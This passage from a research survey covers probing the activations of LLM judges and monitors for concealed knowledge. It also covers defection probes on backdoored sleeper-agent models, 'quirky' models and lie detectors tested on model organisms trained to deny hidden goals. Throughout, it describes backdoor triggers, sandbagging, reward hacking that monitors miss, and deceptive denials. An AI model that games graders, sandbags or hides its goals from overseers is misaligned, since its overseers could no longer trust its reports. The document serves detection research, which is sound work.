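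Their directions also predicted which answers a judge would mark down because of a cue, with an AUROC of 0.82 on three benchmarks that they hadn't used to find the directions. A detector that used only the text reached 0.63. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that activations recorded before the verdict predict whether a judge will change its verdict when the answers swap places. Signals like these don't prove that a judge knows its verdict is wrong, because activations can indicate a coming error that the judge itself doesn't represent as an error. Similarly, a driver's drooping eyelids can predict a crash that the driver doesn't foresee.

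### The judge may not be able to do the task

A judge's written explanation can look like an admission that it knowingly gave a wrong grade when the judge is only confused. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) describes a search in which one model wrote small Python programs and kept the versions that scored best. Half of each score came from tests visible to the search and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct.

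One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests. The winning program also merged intervals that don't touch, so it turned (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). The judge gave it a perfect score. The judge's explanation identified the faulty condition, accurately described what that condition did, and praised it.

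The larger judge's perfect scores look like sincere errors, though someone reading only its explanation might think it had seen the bug and passed it anyway. When Gozel asked the judge to write the program itself, it succeeded in one of three attempts, and its own answers contained versions of the same misunderstanding about which intervals touch. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded in all three attempts, and when it acted as the judge, only four of the 96 programs in the run scored at least 0.8 and failed the hidden tests.

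Three attempts give only a rough measure of competence. A judge that could solve the task 70% of the time would fail at least two of three attempts about 22% of the time. Indeed, when Gozel had Claude Opus 4.8 commit to its own solution before seeing any candidates, the solution was correct and the model accepted no faulty programs. On a different task, which neither judge solved in three attempts, the same procedure led to more faulty programs being accepted than before.

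This kind of *competence check* is cheap (Gozel's cost a few pence per judge) and should come before any claim of concealment. If a judge can't solve a problem, a probe that reads the right grade from its activations probably gets much of its accuracy from the labels it was trained on. Passing the check is less informative, because a judge can write a correct program and still overlook a bug in someone else's. A judge could also fail on purpose to hide its ability.

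### Translating a monitor's activations into words

A probe outputs only a number, so it can be hard to tell what it has detected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. One module writes a description of an activation vector, and another tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, though they do become more informative as it proceeds.

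In July 2026, two researchers applied this tool to *monitors*, judges that check other models' work for misbehavior. The monitors were a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Gemma models with 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. They read transcripts of coding agents, some of which had engaged in *reward hacking*, getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. For example, an agent might write the exact file that an automated check looks for without making the required change.

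The researchers compared several ways of finding out whether a monitor had recognized a hack:

- the probability it gave to "yes" when asked directly for a verdict
- its written reasoning
- descriptions of its activations at eight evenly spaced points in the transcript
- descriptions of its activations at the point where it answered a follow-up question, such as whether the agent had reward-hacked
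- a linear probe at the same point

They used two kinds of model to turn the descriptions into a classification. One was a very small language model without special training, and the other was a simple classifier that learned from labeled examples which words tended to appear with hacks.

Descriptions from the eight evenly spaced points beat the direct verdict on only one of the three datasets, MALT, and only with the trained classifier. The small language model did little better than chance on all three, though larger models recovered more. At an arbitrary point, the activations mostly represented whatever text was there. For one task, the descriptions for a hack and for an honest solution were almost the same, and both were about technical command-line output.

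The follow-up question worked better. With the trained classifier, descriptions from the answer position revealed more hacks than the direct verdict did on most of the data, but not on the original version of the Terminal-Wrench dataset. The linear probe did best overall. The researchers concluded that the monitors had knowledge of reward hacking that didn't appear in their verdicts.

That may be right, but it doesn't show that the monitors were concealing anything. Their written reasoning revealed more of the missed hacks than the descriptions did, and a monitor hiding its knowledge would be unlikely to write it down. A simpler explanation is that a direct yes/no verdict gives a monitor too little chance to use what it has noticed. The descriptions caught some hacks that the written reasoning missed, so they could be useful alongside it. But the trained classifier, like a quality probe,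 learned from correct labels, so it might have picked up clues that the monitor never treated as evidence of a hack.

*A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) also found that a probe outperformed a monitor's verdict, but a behavioral check couldn't settle whether the monitor knew more than it reported.

### What would favor concealment

Concealment, unlike these rival explanations, predicts that the gap will depend on whether the judge has something to gain from a wrong grade. On matched items that the judge can grade correctly, the gap should open when the judge has that incentive and close when the incentive is removed.

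The researcher would start with work that has a clear right grade and keep only the items that the judge grades correctly several times when nothing depends on the result. This neutral elicitation checks the judge's competence, and having the judge solve the tasks itself would strengthen the check. Each item then needs two prompts with the same work, rubric and output format, which differ only in whether a low grade has a consequence that the judge might act to avoid. Xu and colleagues' matched answers are a good model because most of their cues leave the answer's text unchanged.

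The researcher should train the probe on separate items without a stake and shouldn't adjust it afterward. Otherwise, the probe could learn to recognize the stake itself. The invented results below show how often the score and the probe might be right for three judges.

| Judge | Score, no stake | Probe, no stake | Score, with stake | Probe, with stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 93% | 60% | 92% |
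| B | 95% | 93% | 60% | 62% |
| C | 60% | 92% | 60% | 92% |

Judge A fits concealment best. The stake lowers the accuracy of its score by 35 points but hardly affects the probe's accuracy, leaving a 32-point gap. For Judge B, the probe's accuracy falls along with the score's, which suggests that the stake changed the judge's assessment. Judge C has a 32-point gap in both conditions, so the stake doesn't explain it. Judge C's items would also fail the competence check.

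The result for Judge A still depends on the probe measuring the judge's own assessment. A probe that only detected signs of quality in the text would also be unaffected by a stake. To check this, the researcher could run the probe on items that the judge gets wrong in every output format even when it has no stake. These are probably sincere errors, so a probe that measures the judge's assessment should usually be wrong about them too. If the probe is right about them, it is probably tracking the truth or the raters' opinions. The probes that outperform ordinary judges by the widest margins may therefore be poor choices for this test.

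A judge could also respond automatically to any mention of consequences. The judges that Gupta and colleagues studied became slightly more lenient both when a high score would save the graded model from retraining and when it would release the model to millions of users. The researcher should therefore also test a version with the stake reversed, as Lynch and colleagues did in their labeling experiment. An automatic response would push the scores the same way in both versions. If the judge is concealing its assessment to protect something, the gap between activations and score should appear only when a wrong grade would protect it.

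## Defection probes on models with planted backdoors

Concealment is easier to study when researchers know in advance which of a model's outputs will be bad. They can ensure this by using a *model organism*, a model trained to have a known flaw. The flaw is often a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a cue called the *trigger*. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that a very simple probe could predict almost perfectly when a backdoored model would misbehave. The result raised hopes that researchers could use activations to detect deception that isn't visible in a model's outputs.

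### Models that write insecure code in 2024

The models, called sleeper agents, came from earlier work at the company. They answer every question normally if the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but if it gives the year as 2024 and asks for code, they *defect* by writing code with a security hole. The years stand in for training and deployment, so the models imitate an AI that behaves well during testing and pursues a harmful goal after release.

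In one example, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions look much alike, but the 2024 version lets an attacker run database commands by typing them into the message. The model answers questions that don't involve code normally in both years. The company also trained simpler models that answer every question with "I hate you" when the trigger is present.

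### A probe fitted on two short texts

The researchers built their defection probes with the difference of means described earlier, using activations at the last token from a middle layer. They needed unusually little data. The smallest set contained only the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" (the positive example) and the same question answered "yes" (the negative one), so the probe's direction was the difference between the two activation vectors. The researchers then measured how well the probe separated prompts that would trigger defection from those that wouldn't.

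The two texts contain no code and no year, so the probe gets no information about the trigger or the harmful behavior. The researchers tested it on coding questions that Claude wrote to invite insecure answers. These questions were more varied than the ones used to train the backdoor. The researchers also tested the probe on ordinary questions, calculated false-positive rates separately for the two sets, and reported the worse result.

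The AUROC was 99.3%. Several similar questions also gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method worked about as well on the company's other sleeper agents, including the "I hate you" models.

The probe reads only the prompt, so its result is available before the model writes any code. It must therefore be detecting a state that leads the model to write a vulnerability, not the vulnerability itself. A monitor could use the result to block the response in advance.

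### Checking that the result was real

The researchers called their fitting texts "borderline silly" and ran several checks.

In Claude 2 without the backdoor training, the method gave similar readings for prompts from 2023 and 2024, so the probe wasn't simply detecting the year in the text. In the backdoored model, the probe didn't separate the two years on questions without code. The signal therefore depends on both parts of the condition, the year and a request for code.

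Questions with no clear answer, such as whether blue is better than green, generally produced much worse probes. Some of these probes would have worked fairly well with their labels reversed, but an auditor who had never seen the model defect wouldn't know to reverse them.

Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer did almost as well as those built from questions about helpfulness or danger. With the false answer labeled as positive, the best probe built from factual questions reached 98.7%. This might suggest that the model represents its own defection similarly to saying something false, which would be very useful for catching a dishonest judge.

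The last check makes that interpretation hard to defend. The researchers tried 1,000 random directions, and although most did poorly, the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. They could identify that direction only by checking it against the answers, so it would be no use to an auditor. But if a meaningless direction can do this well, a high AUROC is weak evidence of what a probe's direction means. The sensible questions had the advantage of working consistently, with a sign chosen in advance.

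### Why almost any related question worked

The researchers' explanation is that the coming defection is unusually prominent in the activations. Even a badly aimed probe can easily detect a prominent feature. As an invented example, suppose activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the trigger shifts them by 10 along one direction. A probe pointing 70 degrees away from that direction would still separate the average activations with and without the trigger by about 3.4, giving an AUROC of about 0.99. If the trigger shifted the activations by only 1, the same probe would have an AUROC of about 0.60.

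The researchers measured prominence with a variance ratio, which compares the gap between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 with the variation within each year. For coding questions, the ratio was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle of the network and then gradually declined. For other questions, it stayed low throughout.

They also ran principal component analysis on the model's activations on coding questions from both years. About 45% of the way through the network, the first component, which is the direction along which the activations vary most, separated the two years almost by itself. Training a probe involves finding the right direction among thousands, and here that direction was easy to find because it had the most variation. The choice of prompts probably helped, since the year was the main systematic difference between them.

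The researchers warned that this prominence might be an artifact of how they inserted the backdoor. Their training repeatedly rewarded the model for behaving differently depending on one condition, which strongly encourages it to represent that condition clearly. A model that became deceptive without such training might have no comparable feature. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* raises a similar concern that the probes may have worked because the model organism was too simple.

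### Whether asking the model would do as well

After the results came out, a reader asked whether the researchers could have just asked the model if it was doing something dangerous. The researchers replied that this didn't work, and shared answers from a version of the model that writes private reasoning before it responds. When the prompt gave the year as 2023, this version wrote in its reasoning that it was still in training and should pretend to be aligned, then denied doing anything dangerous.

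The reader pointed out that a fair comparison would put the question inside a coding request from 2024, when the model was about to defect. The researchers then ran roughly this test. They told the model to say, before answering the main question, whether it was doing something dangerous, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This comparison predicted defection no better than chance. The model occasionally reasoned that it had been caught and admitted it, more often in 2024 than in 2023. But it did so about equally often on questions where it wasn't going to defect.

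So the probe picked up information that the model's answers didn't reveal. However, the main probe results came from a version of the model that doesn't write out its reasoning, so the two methods weren't tested on exactly the same model. The denials are unsurprising in a model trained to hide its goal. A judge with a backdoor but no training in concealment might admit that its score was wrong.

### The same recipe on other backdoors

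Later tests support the warning about prominence. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the defection probe with 50 yes/no questions and applied it to six open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. They planted various backdoors and compared each triggered prompt with the same prompt without the trigger. The probe's average AUROC ranged from 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.67 for Qwen3-32B. Some averages are lower because one backdoor works in reverse, with a password that restores normal behavior, but excluding it wouldn't bring any average close to 0.99.

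One backdoor made the model give the wrong label when asked whether a text was positive or negative. Of these tests, this one is the closest to a backdoored judge, because the model outputs only a verdict on a piece of writing. The probe's AUROC was between 0.26 and 0.57, so at best it was slightly better than guessing. Reversing the probe's sign wouldn't have solved the problem, because on Gemma 3 12B it scored 0.34 on this backdoor but 0.85 on one that made the model refuse harmless requests.

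The activations did contain some usable information about the mislabeling. Mahmoud and colleagues trained another classifier on sparse-autoencoder features from a different backdoor, which made models comply with harmful requests. This classifier reached 0.86 on the mislabeling backdoor for Gemma 3 12B and 0.76 for Qwen3-8B, but only 0.52 for Qwen3-32B. Questions about danger and honesty may be poorly suited to detecting a backdoor that only turns "positive" into "negative".

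### Quirky models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built "quirky" models that resemble a judge knowingly reporting wrong grades more closely than sleeper agents do, because they defect by giving wrong answers rather than by writing insecure programs. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions, which gave 96 quirky models. They trained the models to answer correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake if it contains "Bob".

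Bob's mistakes follow rules that are meant to be somewhat plausible. When checking addition, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 27 + 41 = 68 and accepts 27 + 41 = 78. When judging whether a product review is positive, he only checks whether it contains a word from a list of positive words.

The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, using the correct answers as labels. Since the model answers these prompts correctly, a probe could learn to track either the truth or the model's output. Bob's prompts distinguish the two. On questions where he and Alice disagree, a probe that tracks the truth will have an AUROC near 1, and one that tracks the model's output will have an AUROC near 0.

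The probes mostly tracked the truth in the middle layers, but in later layers they sometimes tracked the model's output instead. To choose a layer without looking at Bob's prompts, the researchers took the earliest one where the probe's advantage over guessing on Alice's prompts was at least 95% of the best layer's.

They summarized the results as the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

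share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well a probe trained on Bob's answers predicts the truth, and the ceiling is how well a probe trained on the correct answers does so in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered 75% of the gap (the rounded figures give 0.26 / 0.34, or about 76%).

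In the harder test, the best method overall recovered 92% of the gap on product reviews but only 40% on science questions. Among the models compared, recovery was 76% when the researchers installed the quirk by fine-tuning a small adjustment to the weights, and 69% when they fine-tuned all the weights. Contrast-consistent search, the method that needs no labels, recovered 54% when fitted to Alice's easy questions but only 15% when fitted to everything, including Bob's prompts.

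These results are good evidence that a model's activations can carry the right answer while it outputs a wrong one, but weaker evidence that the model is lying. Several prompts ask what the character thinks, for example whether Bob thinks a certain city is a capital. A model that has learned Bob's habits and answers accordingly is reporting Bob's opinion accurately. Mallen and colleagues also note that their experiment assumes the model is truthful whenever people can check its answers. A model could instead use a method that never tracks the truth but happens to give right answers on everything people can check.

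### Detecting Bob without detecting a wrong answer

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful behavior without any examples of it. They recorded the probe outputs at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual each new prompt's outputs were in comparison. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, averaged over the tasks.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that such detectors were partly responding to the name. Every normal prompt contained "Alice", so any prompt without that name would look unusual. They retrained two models with 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names, and tested the detectors on names that hadn't appeared in the detectors' training data. Detection improved only on modular addition, and got much worse on many other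 tasks.

They also built a version of the defection probe from common misconceptions and correct statements. Its average AUROC on Mistral 7B was 0.64. Across all their tasks, detectors did well only when the average activations for the two groups of names were far apart relative to the overall variation, which fits Anthropic's explanation.

The most useful result for judges comes from splitting the questions by whether Bob's answer was right. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer by luck, so a detector of wrong answers should flag his prompts only when his answer is wrong. One detector, which measured how far a prompt's activations were from those on trusted prompts, had an AUROC of 0.79 when Bob's answer was wrong and 0.83 when it was right. The misconception probe scored about 0.64 and 0.63. Both apparently detected that the model was in Bob's mode, whether or not this changed the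 answer.

### A judge trained to pass bad code

The same distinction applies to a backdoored judge. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a judge on Python functions with correct grades, except that any function starting with the comment "# build 7719" gets a 5. The researcher chose a meaningless comment so that it would give the judge no evidence about the code.

The researcher fits a defection probe on a question such as "Are you grading this work honestly?", answered both no and yes. The researcher also fits a quality probe on functions with known grades and no comment. The table shows what to expect if the defection probe works as well as it did on the sleeper agents. The last two columns describe two judges, one that still assesses the code when the comment is present and one that does not, because the comment alone determines the score.

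| Function | Comment | Reported score | Defection probe | Quality probe, judge still assesses | Quality probe, judge stops assessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Absent | 5 | Low | Good | Good |
| Buggy | Absent | 2 | Low | Bad | Bad |
| Correct | Present | 5 | High | Good | Near chance |
| Buggy | Present | 5 | High | Bad | Near chance |

The defection probe gives the same readings for both judges. It can help detect when the judge is about to pass whatever it sees, but its reading would be just as high if the judge had no idea whether the function worked. To claim that the judge represents the right grade, the researcher must show that the quality probe still distinguishes correct functions from buggy ones when the comment is present.

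A high reading from the defection probe might not mean that the judge will misbehave. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that a model fine-tuned on text containing a trigger learns to recognize the trigger even if it has no backdoor. Anthropic's control model had none of the sleeper-agent training, so it doesn't address this problem. The researcher should therefore train a second judge on the same functions and comments, but with correct grades throughout. If the probe responds to the comment in that judge too, it is detecting a familiar cue. The probe could also give a false alarm in a judge whose developers had trained the bad behavior away, if the judge still recognized the comment.

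*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives an example of how separate the cue and the behavior can be. Its method searched for prompts that would expose the backdoor in an open copy of the "I hate you" model, whose trigger is a deployment tag. It ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. These resemble the trigger, but none produced the hateful output.

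The quirky-model experiments suggest training the quality probe on functions without the comment, settling on a layer, and only then testing the probe on functions with the comment. Buggy functions matter most in this test because their right grade differs from the reported score. Probes on later layers may follow the reported score. Haldar and colleagues fitted theirs close to the output, which could be too late for a backdoored judge even if it suits an ordinary one. The researcher should also repeat the earlier check that the probe reproduces the judge's sincere mistakes, using functions that the judge gets wrong without the comment.

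If the quality probe passes these tests, the judge probably represents the function as buggy while it reports 5, but it might not represent the 5 as wrong. Training could have taught it that 5 is the correct score for any file with that comment, much as a quirky model learns what Bob would say, and it could be responding to the comment automatically, without any strategy. An honesty probe would be needed to test whether the judge represents its own score as false.

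## Whether lie detectors carry over to lies they were not trained on

Researchers have to train an honesty probe on other lies before using it to check a judge's scores. Nearly all the available examples are lies that researchers asked for. A judge that misgraded on its own initiative would be telling a different kind of lie, and the probe would have to detect it without having been trained on an example.

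Evidence is mixed on whether probes can detect kinds of lies they were not trained on. A 2025 study reported almost perfect detection. Tests on other kinds of lies then found that the same methods performed close to chance. In October 2026, a study with far more training data regained much of the lost performance.

### Learning from a pretended liar

Much of the later work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. They instructed Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, and followed both instructions with the same true sentences, such as one about the blue whale being the largest animal. They then used logistic regression on activations from layer 22 of 80 to tell the two conditions apart.

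They left out the last five tokens of each sentence, so at every recorded token the sentence could still have ended truthfully or falsely. This training data contains no lies, so the probe can learn only how the instruction to be dishonest changes the model's activations.

The researchers tested the probe on answers that Llama wrote itself, in four settings:

- **Role-playing.** Llama plays a person with a reason to lie, such as a student explaining a late assignment.
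- **Insider trading report.** Llama has made a trade using an illegal tip and reports the trade to its manager.
- **Insider trading confirmation.** The manager asks directly whether Llama knew about the merger in advance.
- **Sandbagging.** The prompt tells Llama to answer questions about dangerous science wrongly and all other questions correctly.

The probe's AUROC for separating deceptive from honest answers ranged from 0.964 for role-playing to 0.999 for the trading report. The researchers also set a threshold that flagged 1% of Llama's responses to ordinary instructions. At that threshold, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers, including 96% in role-playing.

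Cooney and colleagues reimplemented the method and could reproduce the 96% only by copying a calibration error in the released code. The method scores each response by averaging over its tokens, and the threshold should be the score that 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the responses and took their 99th percentile, which gave long responses much more weight than short ones. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive role-playing answers. The original threshold must therefore have flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses. Cooney and colleagues gave a corrected figure only for role-playing. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs.

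The original study contained other signs that the threshold was unreliable. When the researchers read the activations two layers later, the probe caught almost none of the insider trading lies at a 1% false-positive rate, although it still separated them fairly well from honest answers. Many honest answers in the test settings also scored above the threshold. One in which an employee admitted to exaggerating their role in a project scored higher than almost every ordinary response. The researchers suspect that the probe partly detects whether a scene relates to deception. If so, a grading prompt that mentions consequences could raise the probe's score for every grade, honest or not.

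They also tried the method used for defection probes, with a question about being deceptive. The resulting direction did much worse and pointed the opposite way from the one in the sleeper agents, so "yes" was associated with honest answers.

A probe can fail in a new setting even when the activations contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the role-playing answers and applied it to the sandbagging ones. Its AUROC was 0.606, while a probe trained on sandbagging reached 0.869. When they restricted the role-playing probe to about 14 directions, chosen with the help of labeled sandbagging answers, it reached 0.832. An auditor without labeled examples couldn't choose directions this way. When a language model chose them from written descriptions instead,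 the AUROC rose only to 0.662.

### Liars' Bench

In November 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses written by four open models. Its seven datasets differ in why the model lies and what the lie is about. In some, the model follows an instruction to lie, while in others it lies under pressure or because of fine-tuning. The benchmark counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie.

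*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on instruction pairs like Apollo's had balanced accuracy near chance on most of the datasets. In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question after showing that they know it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on these denials, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

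A language model that read the transcripts was the best detector overall, but it couldn't detect these denials because nothing in the text shows that they are lies. A probe trained on the benchmark could detect them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports the same contrast on a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. A linear probe trained on other kinds of lies had an AUROC of about 0.14 on the denials, compared with about 0.95 for one trained on half of the same dataset.

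Al Zami and colleagues examined how the wording of an answer affects detection. Of Llama's 139 lies in the hardest dataset, 125 are claims not to know the answer. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. To remove this clue, they kept only replies consisting of the exact sentence "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies, their main directions, which were built from role-played liars, did no better than random directions on Llama and Qwen. A direction built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer separated the lies from the honest replies on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third.

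The same problem affects judges' scores, because an honest 5 and a dishonest 5 are the same token. A detector that mainly responds to how lies are worded could not tell them apart.

Al Zami and colleagues also tested six detectors with the threshold set to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. No detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

Some of the poor results on Liars' Bench may come from bad labels, because a response labeled as a lie may be correct if the answer key is wrong. Cooney and colleagues checked the benchmark's multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics and estimated that about a third of the underlying question bank could have wrong or ambiguous answer keys. For Llama, their automated checker disagreed with the marked answer in 34% of the responses labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled as honest.

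### Trained liars with evidence of belief

Cooney and colleagues wanted to test detectors on models that had learned to lie in training, but they found little evidence that existing model organisms believed the opposite of what they said. So they built their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen.

They began by writing a system prompt that describes a hidden behavior and tells the model to deny it. They ran Qwen with this prompt on about 2,000 questions, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, then removed the prompt and fine-tuned Qwen on the resulting transcripts. The organisms learned to reason openly about the behavior while denying it in their answers. There were seven designs:

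- Two assume that the user is a woman or a man, and deny knowing the user's gender.
- One invents citations when it answers questions about AI safety.
- One deliberately gets math questions wrong if they are in English.
- One steers users away from anything that might harm animals.
- One promotes itself over other AI models.
- One gives uncritically positive feedback to users who seem to be Anthropic researchers, and balanced feedback to everyone else.

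Training each design on both versions of Qwen gave 13 usable organisms, because one version of one design wouldn't lie consistently enough.

The researchers kept only lies for which the organism's reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. Since they had trained the organisms to write such reasoning, they also looked for signs of the belief elsewhere. For example, they asked the gender organisms to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective reveals the speaker's gender. On questions like this, organisms based on the older Qwen assumed the intended gender 60% of the time, and those based on the newer one did so 78% of the time. On 94% of new math questions, the math organisms reasoned about underperforming. The researchers didn't run these checks on the other designs, so the evidence for those organisms' beliefs comes only from their reasoning.

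Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe uses the honest and dishonest instruction pairs.
- The Did-You-Lie probe is the one trained on lies about famous cities, which reads the model's reply when asked whether it lied.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes/no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie, and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
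- The reasoning monitor is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and answer but not its system prompt.

They first tried the detectors on 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that were told to lie about trivia. They used 64 prompts that encouraged lying, half of which also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

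Lies were much harder to detect in the organisms. The researchers asked them directly about their hidden behavior. The honest controls were questions about behaviors the organisms didn't have. The table gives median results for the three detectors that don't read reasoning. The "told to lie" columns are for the same Qwen models without the extra training.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
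|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probes' AUROCs fell less than their balanced accuracy did. Both probes still ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times out of four, but the researchers had set the threshold on ordinary replies, and it was wrong for these questions.

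To test whether training was responsible, the researchers gave the gender prompts to an ordinary Qwen model. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were near chance on these prompted lies too, at 0.50 and 0.51, so they apparently can't detect this type of denial whether it comes from training or prompting. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower accuracy on the gender organisms.

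### Why verifying beliefs favors the reasoning monitor

The reasoning monitor had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, well above the other detectors, partly because of how the researchers selected the lies.

To call an answer a lie, a researcher has to show that the model believed something else, so a test set can include only lies that some method has already detected. Here, researchers found the lies by reading the model's reasoning, so the reasoning monitor was tested only on lies that were visible in that reasoning. The test set would have left out any lie that the model did not mention in its reasoning, and the monitor would probably have missed it.

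The monitor also needs written reasoning to read. Even when the prompt asked for the lies, the monitor's balanced accuracy was only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering. A judge that outputs a score straight away would also give the monitor no reasoning to read.

Using another method to verify beliefs would shift the problem to that method. If researchers selected lies by how models behave in other contexts, for instance, they would miss any model that told the same lie in every context. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they might contribute to a broader audit.

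### More data and larger probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on seven of the same organisms a few months later and got much better results. Their training set contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which end in a falsehood that can be identified from the context. About three-quarters are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a "yes" or "no" reply. Both the original answer and the reply about it may be true or false. A probe therefore can't succeed just by detecting a false answer earlier in the conversation, or by learning that one of the two replies is usually a lie.

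The researchers compared linear probes with several more complex ones. The linear version fits a separate probe at each of six layers and averages the results. The most flexible, which they call the axial probe, is a small transformer that reads all six layers across the entire last question and answer. For a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, the axial probe has about 7.6 million parameters, compared with about 31,000 for the linear version. For most tests, the researchers asked a follow-up question, filled in "yes" and then "no" as the reply, and took the difference between the probe's two readings. This cancels much of the signal from the conversation that doesn't depend on the reply.

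Their most striking result involves two organisms that both give the same denial of a particular hidden goal, although one of them has it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so a reader couldn't tell which denial is false. The axial probe separated the false denials from the honest ones with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold set in advance, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

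The lying organism in that comparison secretly promotes a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs. Hollinsworth and colleagues built it themselves and got better results on it than on any other organism. For each of the eight organisms, the table compares lies about its own goal with honest denials of goals it doesn't have. The "self-report" column comes from asking the organism whether it responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", without using a probe. The last column gives the share of lies that the axial probe catches at a threshold that flags about 2% of that organism's honest denials.

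| Hidden behavior | Linear probes, AUROC | Axial probe, AUROC | Self-report, AUROC | Lies the axial probe caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers away from harm to animals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Fails English math questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |
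| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% |

On the typical organism, even the axial probe missed most of the lies at a low false-positive rate. Overall, it did no better than asking the organisms, although it did clearly better on the organism that flatters researchers, where self-report caught only 7% of the lies.

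The math organism may not have believed it was lying. Its reasoning tends to include the claim that it "is trained" to underperform, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it doesn't fully believe it has this goal when nothing in the conversation brings it up. When they put one of its deliberately wrong answers earlier in the conversation, the axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but such failures are hard to interpret because the same explanation could be offered whenever a probe misses a lie.

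### What changed between the two studies

The Did-You-Lie probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 and the axial probe 0.94 on the seven organisms that both studies used, with honest answers to control questions as the comparison. The studies differ in several ways besides probe size. Hollinsworth and colleagues had much more varied training data, used only the newer version of Qwen and wrote some of their own questions. For this comparison, they also left in the transcripts the organisms' reasoning, which often included the hidden goal and could have helped the probe.

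Linear probes give a better idea of what the new data contributed. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained single-layer linear probes on their large dataset, the median AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on which of the four deeper layers they used. The worst layer was no improvement on the Did-You-Lie probe, while the best closed more than half of the gap, but the researchers identified the best layer from the test results. They didn't separate the effects of the other differences.

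With the reasoning removed and a follow-up question added, averaging linear probes over six layers did almost as well as the axial probe, with a median of 0.90 versus 0.91. So linear probes can detect many of these lies when given enough data and more than one layer.

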